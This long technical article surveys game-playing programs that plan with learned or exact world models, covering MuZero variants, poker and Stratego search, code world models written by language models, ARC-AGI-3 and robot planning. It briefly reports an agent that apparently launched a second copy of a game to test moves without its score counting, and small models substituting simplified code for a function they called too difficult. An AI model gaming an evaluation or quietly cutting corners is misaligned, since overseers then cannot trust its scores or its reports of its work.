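In the puzzle game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears in a random empty cell after each move. Stochastic MuZero used 100 simulations per move (Mononofu, 2022, *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*). HyperAI's leaderboard *2048 On 2048* gives rounded average scores of 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero, 500,000 for AlphaZero with the true simulator and 300,000 for the original MuZero. Replacing the exact rules with a learned model thus lowered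 the score little or not at all, while leaving chance out of the model lowered it by about 40%.

Schrittwieser's post also says that Stochastic MuZero outperformed the best earlier programs, which used the exact rules. That claim seems too strong. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), a dissertation, reports about 510,000 points for Stochastic MuZero and 609,104 for an earlier program that used the exact rules, though the two may have had different amounts of time per move.

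In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong setting of GNU Backgammon. GNUbg searches three moves ahead using the exact rules. Each turn has about 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls, so it examines several million positions per decision. Stochastic MuZero uses 1,600 simulations, according to its pseudocode. It played better with more simulations, unlike MuZero in most Atari games. The result shows that the learned model was accurate enough for search to be useful. It doesn't show that a learned model is better than the exact rules, because the two programs also evaluate positions differently.

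Both games suit the method because they have few chance outcomes at each step. In 2048, at most 15 cells are empty after a move and the new tile is a 2 or a 4, so there are no more than 30 possible outcomes. In a game with hundreds of possible draws, many draws would have to share a code, because there are only 32 codes.

### Why hidden cards are not like dice

Schrittwieser points out that an opponent's hidden cards can look like chance to a player who cannot see them. But an opponent, unlike dice, can choose what to reveal. A bet gives information about the bettor's cards, and how much depends on how the bettor plays other hands.

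Suppose there are two chips in the pot, and the bettor holds a winning or a losing card with equal probability. Only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet two more chips, and the caller can then fold or match the bet. The bettor always bets with a winning card, and bluffs with a losing card with probability *b*. When the caller faces a bet, the chance that it is a bluff is

b / (1 + b)

Calling a bluff wins four chips, and calling a winning card loses two. Folding wins and loses nothing further.

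| Bettor bluffs with a losing card | Chance that a bet is a bluff | Average gain from calling |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −2 |
| Half the time | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always | 1/2 | +1 |

The caller has the same card and faces the same bet in every row, but the right reply changes because it depends on what the bettor would have done with a losing card, even when the bettor holds a winning one. The bettor's best play also depends on the caller's strategy. If the bettor bluffs half the time and the caller calls half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Both players must randomise in this equilibrium because a predictable bettor or caller would be easy to beat. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, notes that chess and other games without hidden information always have an optimal strategy that involves no randomness.

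An exact simulator of this game gives the result for any pair of cards and any sequence of bets, but not the probability of 1/3 that a bet is a bluff, which comes from the players' strategies. To search properly, a program needs a belief state, which is all the public information plus a probability for each possible set of hidden cards.

A poker program's search has to cover all 1,326 two-card hands the program itself could hold, not just the one it was dealt, as well as the opponent's possible hands. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) explains why. If a program holding two kings searches only positions in which it has two kings, the simulated opponent will play as if it knew about the kings. The program would then expect its big bets to make no money and would never learn to disguise them.

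### Poker programs with given rules

The standard way to compute such strategies is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). It starts with arbitrary strategies for both players and improves them over many rounds. In each round it calculates, for every hand, how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling, raising and folding have regrets of 6, 2 and −4, it calls with probability 0.75, raises with probability 0.25 and never folds. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

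No-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any number of chips, is far too large for CFR to process in full. DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at the two-player version, solved a small part of the game before each decision. It looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate values at the edge of the search, much as AlphaZero does. The network took the probabilities of all the hands each player might hold, rather than a single deal of the cards, and returned a value for every hand. From one decision to the next, DeepStack kept the probabilities of its own hands and the values of the opponent's, so that each new solution remained consistent with its earlier play. Schmid, one of DeepStack's creators, calls this continual re-solving.

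Libratus, which also beat top professionals, relied on a simplified version of poker that treated similar situations as the same. Student of Games (2023), by Schmid and colleagues, extended DeepStack's approach into a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It played chess and Go strongly, and beat the best openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em and the best program at the board game *Scotland Yard*.

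Kubíček and Lisý point out that all of these programs need explicit rules, both to build the search tree and to track beliefs. The programs successfully learned to estimate values under hidden information, but they searched with an exact model.

### LAMIR

Kubíček and Lisý's own program, LAMIR, learns the model too. Its representation function turns what one player knows into a latent state. Its dynamics function takes both players' latent states and their simultaneous moves, and predicts their next latent states, the reward, and whether the game has ended. Another function predicts the legal moves. LAMIR checks its predicted latent states the same way EfficientZero does.

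Even with an accurate model, there would be too many hidden possibilities to search. LAMIR therefore learns an abstraction, which sorts everything a player might know in a given public situation into a limited number of groups. The paper tests grouping by legal moves, by the strategy that a separate policy network outputs, and by the player's past moves. During play, LAMIR builds a small tree from these groups, solves it with a version of CFR, finds the group that matches its actual hand and plays that group's strategy.

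At the edge of the search tree, each player chooses one of ten ways to continue, and a network estimates the result for each pair of choices. With 20 groups and up to 15 moves per player, a search one move deep can have up to 20² × 15² × 10² = 9 million endpoints. Searching one move deeper could multiply this by 225. LAMIR searched only one move ahead in all the reported experiments.

The test games involve hidden bids and no chance. In Goofspiel, each player has a set of numbered cards and secretly bids one of them for each prize, and the version used here does not reveal the losing bid. In Oshi-Zumo, players bid coins to push a token towards the other's end of a track. The researchers measured exploitability, which is how much more an ideal opponent could win against a strategy than against equilibrium play:

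exploitability = (best opponent's result against the strategy) − (opponent's result at equilibrium)

Exploitability is zero only for a strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. In five-card Goofspiel and a small version of Oshi-Zumo, LAMIR had lower exploitability than Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play method that learns a policy and does not search, provided LAMIR had enough groups. With 30 groups in Goofspiel, enough to keep every possibility separate, LAMIR recovered the structure of the real game, and its remaining exploitability came mainly from errors in the predicted rewards. In Oshi-Zumo, five groups were enough to represent 625 possibilities when LAMIR grouped them by legal moves. But in Goofspiel, LAMIR did worse than RNaD when it grouped possibilities only by the recommended strategy.

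Nobody can compute exploitability in the larger games, so LAMIR was tested in more than 100,000 games against RNaD, using 20 groups. Some decisions in these games involve more than 10¹⁸ possible hidden states.

| LAMIR's grouping | 10-card Goofspiel | 13-card Goofspiel | 15-card Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| By legal moves | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| By recommended strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

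The table gives LAMIR's win rates. An earlier program, SePoT, searches with the exact rules but won only 52% of its games against RNaD in 13-card Goofspiel. Kubíček and Lisý think this is because most of the searches were too large for it to attempt. LAMIR's approximate model with few groups was more useful here than exact rules with too many hidden states, although LAMIR and SePoT did not play each other.

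A high win rate against RNaD does not show that LAMIR is hard to exploit, since a strong player can still lose to much weaker attackers, as KataGo did. Grouping different histories together also makes a player forget what it knew, and CFR's guarantee then holds only in special cases, which include Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo but not Battleship, Stratego or a version of chess with hidden pieces. LAMIR does not model chance, so it isn't suited to poker. A simulator also gave it complete games during training, including both players' private information, which someone who had only played from one side would not have.

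### SkyNet

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) tests a much simpler change to MuZero on the card game *Skyjo*. Each player has a grid of 12 cards, mostly face down, and tries to finish with a low total by replacing or revealing cards. SkyNet uses the same search as MuZero and does not compute probabilities for the hidden cards. However, its network also learns to predict who will win and how the players will rank, and its input includes whose point of view to take.

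SkyNet won 36% of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero early in training, 67% after 500 rounds of training and 75% after 1,000. Haile also tested how much a linear formula could recover about the hidden cards from the latent states. With SkyNet's latent states, the formula explained 17% of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards, while with MuZero's it did no better than guessing the average. Haile calls SkyNet "belief-aware", which is generous because the network retained only a trace of information about the hidden cards, much less than a belief state would contain.

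The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. It also compares SkyNet with a version of MuZero that has no chance nodes, so some of the gain might disappear against Stochastic MuZero. *Skyjo* avoids most of the difficulty of poker because players cannot look at their own face-down cards. They therefore have little private knowledge and hardly anything to bluff about, and the hidden cards behave much like unrolled dice.

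### Stratego with and without search

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Each side has about 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so a program cannot list them all the way DeepStack lists poker hands.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) avoided the problem by choosing moves directly from a policy, without search. DeepMind trained the policy through self-play using Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD). DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on the Gravon website and reached third place in the rankings there.

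Samuel Sokota and colleagues combined self-play with search during play in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). A network trained on the program's own games generates likely positions for the hidden pieces, and the search uses a sample of these, rather than every possible arrangement, to improve on the policy's choice of move. The program plays well above the level of the best humans, and training cost only a few thousand dollars. The researchers improved the self-play method as well as adding search, so the gap between the two programs does not measure the value of search alone.

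Both Stratego programs trained on exact simulators instead of learning the rules, and the 2025 program also searches with one. For that search, it had to learn the distribution over hidden pieces, which cannot be derived from the rules.

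## Game rules written as code by language models

Human programmers wrote the exact simulators behind AlphaZero, DeepStack and the Stratego programs. Language models can now do some of this work by turning a description of a game into a program, called a code world model, which ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses as its simulator. People can read and correct such a program, unlike MuZero's networks. Correct code stays accurate however far ahead the search looks, so errors don't compound as they can with a learned network. But if the code leaves out a rule, it is wrong every time that rule applies.

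### From written rules to a simulator

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a two-player game in plain text and records of five games in which both players moved at random. From these, Gemini wrote Python functions that list the legal moves in a position and return the position that follows a move. Other functions give the rewards, the probabilities of chance events such as dice rolls, and what each player can see.

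The first draft often contains mistakes, so the system turns every recorded move into tests. The code has to reproduce the next position, the rewards and the legal moves without crashing. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and writes a corrected version. The system keeps several versions and usually corrects one that already passes most tests or has had few corrections. It stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 attempts.

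Suppose the code for Connect Four does not count diagonal lines as wins. The tests would expose this mistake only if one of the five recorded games ended with a diagonal line, because the code would then predict that play continues.

Before each move, the search runs 1,000 simulations inside the finished program. It has no policy network, and it usually evaluates a new position by playing ten random games from there. Gemini can also write a value function, which helped in two of the games. The system could detect this improvement by playing practice games inside its own program.

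Lehrach and colleagues tried the method on ten games. They invented four so that Gemini could not have seen the games' code in its training data. One of the four, generalised chess, uses a 5 × 5 board with infantry, cavalry and a general on each side. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and had the same rules and game records. Accuracy in the table is the share of tests that the code passed on new games, and the results are averaged over moving first and second.

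| Game | New | Hidden information | Calls to Gemini | Accuracy | Result against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | No | 2 | 100% | Nearly all draws |
| Connect Four | No | No | 2 | 100% | Won 100% |
| Backgammon | No | No | 17 | 99.9% | Won 100% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | No | 2 | 100% | Won 91% |
| Generalised chess | Yes | No | 5 | 100% | Won 100% |
| Leduc poker | No | Yes | 4 | 99.8% | Ahead by 0.8 points a game |
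| Bargaining | No | Yes | 23 | 98.3% | 8.9 points to 4.0 |
| Gin rummy | No | Yes | 500 | 74.6% | Won nearly all by forfeit |
| Quadranto | Yes | Yes | 6 | 100% | Won 83%, lost 13% |
| Hand of War | Yes | Yes | 144 | 98.1% | Won 34%, lost 59% |

The researchers count this as matching or beating Gemini in every game except Hand of War. However, many of the wins are little evidence of better planning. Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon games and 189 of the 200 chess games because it failed to give a legal move in time, and players were not told which moves were legal. Connect Four is better evidence, since only three of the 200 wins there were forfeits.

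A comparison with the same search running on the real rules is more informative. The two searches were about equally strong in Connect Four and drew every game of tic-tac-toe. But in backgammon, the search with Gemini's code lost more than 90% of its games, although the code was 99.9% accurate. This result does not fit Lehrach and colleagues' statement that neither side clearly wins any of the games without hidden information. Both sides searched in the same way, so rare errors in the code may have caused the backgammon losses, but the experiment does not establish this.

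### Hidden cards

For card games, Gemini also writes an inference function. It takes everything one player has seen and done and returns a complete history of the game, including the deal and the opponent's moves, that is consistent with it. The system tests the function by replaying that history in the game's code and checking that the player would have seen the same things.

In a simplified poker game with a jack, a queen and a king, a player holding the king knows that the opponent has the jack or the queen. A history that deals this player the queen fails the test. But a function that always gives the opponent the jack would pass, because the test checks only whether the hidden cards are possible, while a belief state also needs their probabilities.

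In the main experiments, the records of the five games also included all the hidden cards, although the players could not see them during the matches. The researchers call this an open deck. They also tried a closed deck, in which the records contain only what one player saw. The system then cannot test hidden positions directly and can only check that the inference function and the game code together reproduce that player's observations.

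With a closed deck, the program still matched or beat Gemini in most games, but its lead in bargaining shrank from 4.9 points (8.9 to 4.0) to 0.6 (7.1 to 6.5). The program did better than before in Hand of War, perhaps because Gemini was free to represent the hidden cards more simply.

The method failed on gin rummy even with an open deck. The game's scoring has several stages, and after 500 attempts the code still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong. The program beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game, and it forfeited 94% of its own games against a search that used the real rules.

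All these programs started with much more information than MuZero did. The method saves the work of programming a simulator, but somebody must already know the rules and write them down. With an open deck, somebody must also record the hidden states.

### Training a small model to write simulators

Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, tried to get usable code from a much smaller model without repeated corrections. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 23 games and tested it on seven others. The model first learned to imitate correct programs. It then practised writing its own and received a reward that depended on four kinds of checks:

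- The code compiles and contains the required functions.
- It runs through 100 random games without crashing or contradicting itself.
- It agrees with about five short scenarios that a stronger language model wrote from the rules.
- Its invented histories match what the player saw.

| Check | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code structure | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Random games | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
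| Agreement with the rules | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Hidden information | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

Training helped, but the overall score overstates the small model's ability because much of it comes from code that runs but doesn't follow the game's rules. Some programs contained a comment that the function for hidden histories was too difficult, followed by a simplified substitute. Serapio and colleagues did not test how well a search would play using any of this code. They point out that the scenarios used to check the rules may contain mistakes.

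### A program that passes its tests and loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies what happens when the recorded games don't show one of the rules. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak to Lehrach and colleagues' generalised chess. If both generals survive 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more pieces wins. The tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). In separate runs, 28% to 43% of games between skilled search programs reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% to 7% of random games.

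He then asked GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the game 20 times from a rulebook that left out the tiebreak, with about 40 random games as tests. In ten attempts, the random games included one that the tiebreak decided, and none of those programs passed. Nine of the other ten programs passed every test.

Search using those nine programs then played against the same search using the true rules. The programs scored 0.345 on average, counting draws as half; an even match would give about 0.5. When the rulebook included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

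The model's programs might have had other faults, so Aguilar Martín wrote one by hand that was correct except for the missing tiebreak. The side using it scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the true rules. The omission therefore lowered the score by 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117.

The incomplete code matched the true rules on at least 98% of the positions the search visited. Its few errors had a large effect because they came at the end of the game and changed who won.

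### How many test games are enough

If a rule affects a fraction of random games, called its rarity, then each independent test game misses it with probability 1 − rarity. All N test games miss it with probability (1 − rarity)ᴺ. Multiplying by the play cost gives the expected harm:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, the results are:

| Test games N | Chance that all miss the rule | Danger |
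|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

A danger of 0.055 means that the omission would lower the score by 0.055 points a game, averaged over many attempts. Most programs would lose the full 0.091 points, and the tests would reject the rest. Running 100 test games instead of 20 takes little effort and removes most of the danger here. But if a rule decides only one random game in 10,000, an engineer would need about 46,000 test games for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

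The second factor in the formula follows from elementary probability, but the play cost has to be measured. Aguilar Martín also proves that this cost cannot exceed the probability that, at least once in a game, the search runs the code on a situation that the code gets wrong. The formula assumes that a program is safe once the tests have included the rule, so it leaves out cases where the model is shown the rule at work and still fails to write it down.

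Such dangerous rules seem to be uncommon in small games. Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions in tic-tac-toe and found no error that would affect the search. He also tried several extra rules in Connect Four, but those that mattered to skilled players also came up often in random play. The problem arises only in games where skilled and random players end up in very different positions.

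Inference functions can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín designed a small game called Beacon and gave it a deliberately faulty inference function. The function passed 2,000 random test games without a mismatch, then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent search program exposed the fault. This fix takes little effort, but the search program needed the true rules. If nobody knows the rules, the test games would have to come from skilled play in the real environment.

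### Translating rules and inferring them

Detecting a missing rule was easier than getting a model to write it. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini examples of the tiebreak, including 54 from real games, and neither wrote the rule. With 120 artificial examples, GPT-5.4's code became so muddled that it predicted less than 1% of the test moves correctly. When he stated the tiebreak in the rulebook, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on the first attempt.

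He repeated the test with initial samples of 40, 120 or 200 games and fresh games after each correction. None of the 120 programs contained the tiebreak. He then found that the error messages had left out the correct results, so the models could hardly have learned from them. He fixed this and tried 12 more times. Again no program contained the tiebreak, although nine got nearly everything else right.

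Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translated the rules they received but did not infer missing ones. The models may have given more weight to a rulebook that looked complete than to a few odd results. This explains at most part of the failure, because none of five attempts at the original chess variant passed the tests when the models had no rulebook.

The finding covers two models from one family and mostly concerns one rule that he designed to be rare. He calls the broader claim, that no language model could do better, a conjecture.

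### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests the ability that was missing in those experiments. It is a set of small video games that come with no instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so there is no time pressure. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones are harder and require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

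There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score rewards players who learn from few actions. For each level completed,

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions used)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a program that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking does not count as an action. Later levels count for more. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

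According to *VISTA* (2026), the baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who played in 90-minute sessions with at most 30 minutes per game. For each level, it is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means matching this baseline on every level, which is better than a typical person would do, because many did not finish every game. When the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two participants completed each one. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten participants solved one public game, but only six of 12 solved another.

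When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By November, three companies had models scoring above 97%, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
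| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0% |

Part of the rise comes from a change in the setup. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% for this reason. But scores in the standard setup alone rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Some models still score low, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.6% in November.

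GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience than people to learn the games. With the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Whether the successful agents built models

GPT-6 Astra's notes came close to an explicit model. It recorded object positions, the rules it had worked out and the steps of its plans in a compact notation of its own. One note gives the turn number and the player's coordinates, inventory and facing direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5, which translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

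In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added combat rules and patrol movements. Another program compared the first program's predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra had built a code world model without a rulebook. ARC Prize's human participants had no such tools, so this test is not a fair comparison with people.

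These observations show that a strong agent may write a model, but not that it needs one. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), by Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET, describes an agent that writes a Python simulator of each game, checks it against everything seen so far and plans with it. Using GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58% on the public games. Rodionov tested the need for a simulator more directly in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which compares four versions of such an agent. The first only had to keep notes in plain text, and the second also had to maintain a simulator. The third was also told regularly to simplify its simulator, and the fourth also had to check that the simulator reproduced every recorded screen exactly.

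| Version | GPT-5.4, high effort | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | 34.2% | 40.7% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| Simulator | 33.5% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 69.7% |
| Simulator, simplified | 30.6% | 53.1% | 58.4% | 73.1% |
| Simulator, simplified and checked | 39.2% | 53.7% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

Requiring a simulator did not reliably help, but the version with all three requirements always came first, sometimes only narrowly. It used about two to three times as much computation as the agent with text notes. A better language model usually made more difference than a better way of modelling the game. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent with text notes completed all 183 public levels and scored 96.0%, while the agent with a checked simulator scored 98.8%.

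The comparison has a few weaknesses. The agents with text notes could still write and run short programs, so some may have simulated parts of a game. Rodionov ran each version only once per game. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data might have included those games.

An exact simulator would have been useful to Rodionov's agents. While he was developing his first system, one of them apparently started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. He blocked this before the experiments reported here.

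The ARC-AGI-3 results show that language models can infer unstated rules, at least in games like these, which limits Aguilar Martín's finding but does not contradict it. Even GPT-5.4, which never inferred his tiebreak, made some progress on the public games with Rodionov's tools. The ARC-AGI-3 agents could choose actions to test their guesses, whereas Aguilar Martín's models only received records of games. The ARC-AGI-3 levels also make players use the rules they need to learn, while Aguilar Martín's tiebreak did not show up in most random games.

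A simulator that reproduces every recorded screen can still lack a rule, but the agent's records come from its own attempts to win, so they are more likely than records of random play to cover the situations that matter. ARC Prize also points out that the games have clear goals and fixed rules with no element of chance, unlike much of the real world. An agent can usually discover a wrong guess about the rules within a few moves, and after a failed attempt it only has to restart.

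## Planning outside games

Tasks outside games vary widely in how much harm a failure does and how well a program can predict one. Formal proof comes closest to chess, because a program can check every step exactly. The real task in video compression is itself software, so engineers can let a planner practise on it as often as they want. Robots mostly depend on approximate models, and nobody has an adequate simulator of a market or an election.

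### Formal proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The state of an unfinished proof is the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A user applies a tactic, a short command that performs one logical step, and Lean computes the new state. Lean is therefore an exact simulator for proofs, and a search can return to any earlier state and try another tactic.

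*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A tactic is a line of text, so the program cannot list every possible one and instead samples tactics from the network, as Sampled MuZero does with robot movements.

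Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic and values a split by its longest branch. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the split is worth −7, not −10, the sum of the two.

Unlike a chess program, which starts every game from the same position, a theorem prover such as AlphaProof needs many different problems to practise on. To supply these, a language model translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the statements did not match the original problem, but this did no harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The main stage of training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days.

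Increasing AlphaProof's search from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised its success rate by more than 10 percentage points on two difficult sets of problems, whereas MuZero's searches in Atari had stopped improving at about 100 simulations. Exact rules probably explain part of the difference, though a search also has more to find in a hard proof than in most Atari screens. Training mattered more than search. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not match with far longer searches. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem itself, which added another 15 percentage points but could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

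At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score, although it needed days of computation. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another system that combines search with Lean and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

An exact simulator made AlphaProof's search reliable, but general-purpose language models have since proved major results without this kind of tree search. Lean guarantees only that a proof is valid for the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. People therefore translated AlphaProof's test problems into Lean by hand.

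### Video compression

A codec is a program that compresses video for storage and streaming. VP9, a codec that YouTube uses widely, chooses a number from 0 to 255 for each frame that sets how strongly to compress it. The finished video should stay below a target size, so data used on a quiet opening scene is not available for a fast ending. VP9 also describes frames by reference to other frames, so a poor choice for one frame can lower the quality of several.

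In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero to make these choices. They compared each attempt with MuZero's average past performance on the same video and target size. If both stayed within the limit, the one with better picture quality won. Otherwise, the one that exceeded the limit by less won. MuZero received a reward of 1 for beating its past performance and −1 for falling short.

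The program trained on 20,000 clips of three to seven seconds each, with 200 simulations per decision. Training unrolled the model for five steps, as in board games, but a five-second clip at 30 frames per second needs about 150 decisions, so the value function had to account for most of each decision's consequences. The researchers also trained the model to predict details of the encoding, because they found that predicting only the policy and the value did not produce a model that the search could use.

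On 3,062 test clips, MuZero needed 4.72% less data than the codec's usual method for the same quality, and a version with an extra incentive to save data needed 6.28% less. Quality here was measured by differences between pixels. On VMAF, a measure meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. MuZero exceeded the target size in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the usual method. According to DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022), the system saved an average of 4% on the part of YouTube's live traffic where the company introduced it. Google DeepMind (2023) later extended the work to decisions about how to group frames and which to use as references.

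The saving is real, but it is weak evidence for planning with a learned model. In the published tests, MuZero chose each number with its policy network alone, because searching would take too long during encoding. The learned model was useful only during training, when the program could also run the real encoder. The reward itself depends on encoding each video several times at the same target size. Google DeepMind's overview, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, still describes robotics and industrial systems as future challenges.

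### Robot planning from recorded video

Search can greatly help a robot that has an accurate simulator. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm and Octo, a policy that learned from demonstrations. Adding Monte Carlo tree search, with up to ten minutes of search per attempt, raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points, to 87.4%. With 30 minutes and a learned value function, the rate reached 91.6%. The search used the same simulator as the test, so its predictions were always right.

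Real robots have to plan with less accurate models. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the hidden parts of a clip. It predicts features of the image instead of pixels, so it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts how a movement of the robot's arm will change those features. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for success.

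The system plans by comparing the features it predicts for possible movements with those of a picture of the goal. It looks only one movement ahead and searches with the cross-entropy method, using ten rounds of 800 possible movements. The arm then makes the chosen movement, of up to 13 cm, and the system plans again from a new camera image.

Each decision takes 16 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 2 milliseconds for each of the 8,000 predictions. Nvidia's Cosmos, a larger model that generates video, needed four minutes for 800 predictions, or 0.3 seconds each. In one lab, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never managed to pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

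The table gives success rates for V-JEPA 2-AC and for Octo, which acts without planning. Each rate is an average over two labs that did not appear in the recordings, with ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
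| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The results for picking up and placing objects depended on people supplying pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of movements, so it did not have to work out that the arm must grasp an object before carrying it. Assran and colleagues explain that planning without these pictures requires looking further ahead, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions before settling on one that worked.

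### Training inside recorded Minecraft

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a policy inside a learned model of the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools in a large three-dimensional world. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing and never played the real game during training. The researchers ruled out real play because a robot often can't practise safely with a half-trained policy.

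Dreamer 4 learns to predict the video and to copy the players, then improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined play. Each imagined sequence begins from a recorded situation, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from what it copied. This should help keep the policy in situations that the model predicts accurately, much as the policy prior does in MuZero's search. The researchers also avoided training the model's video predictions on play selected for its success, because that would have made the model predict success too often.

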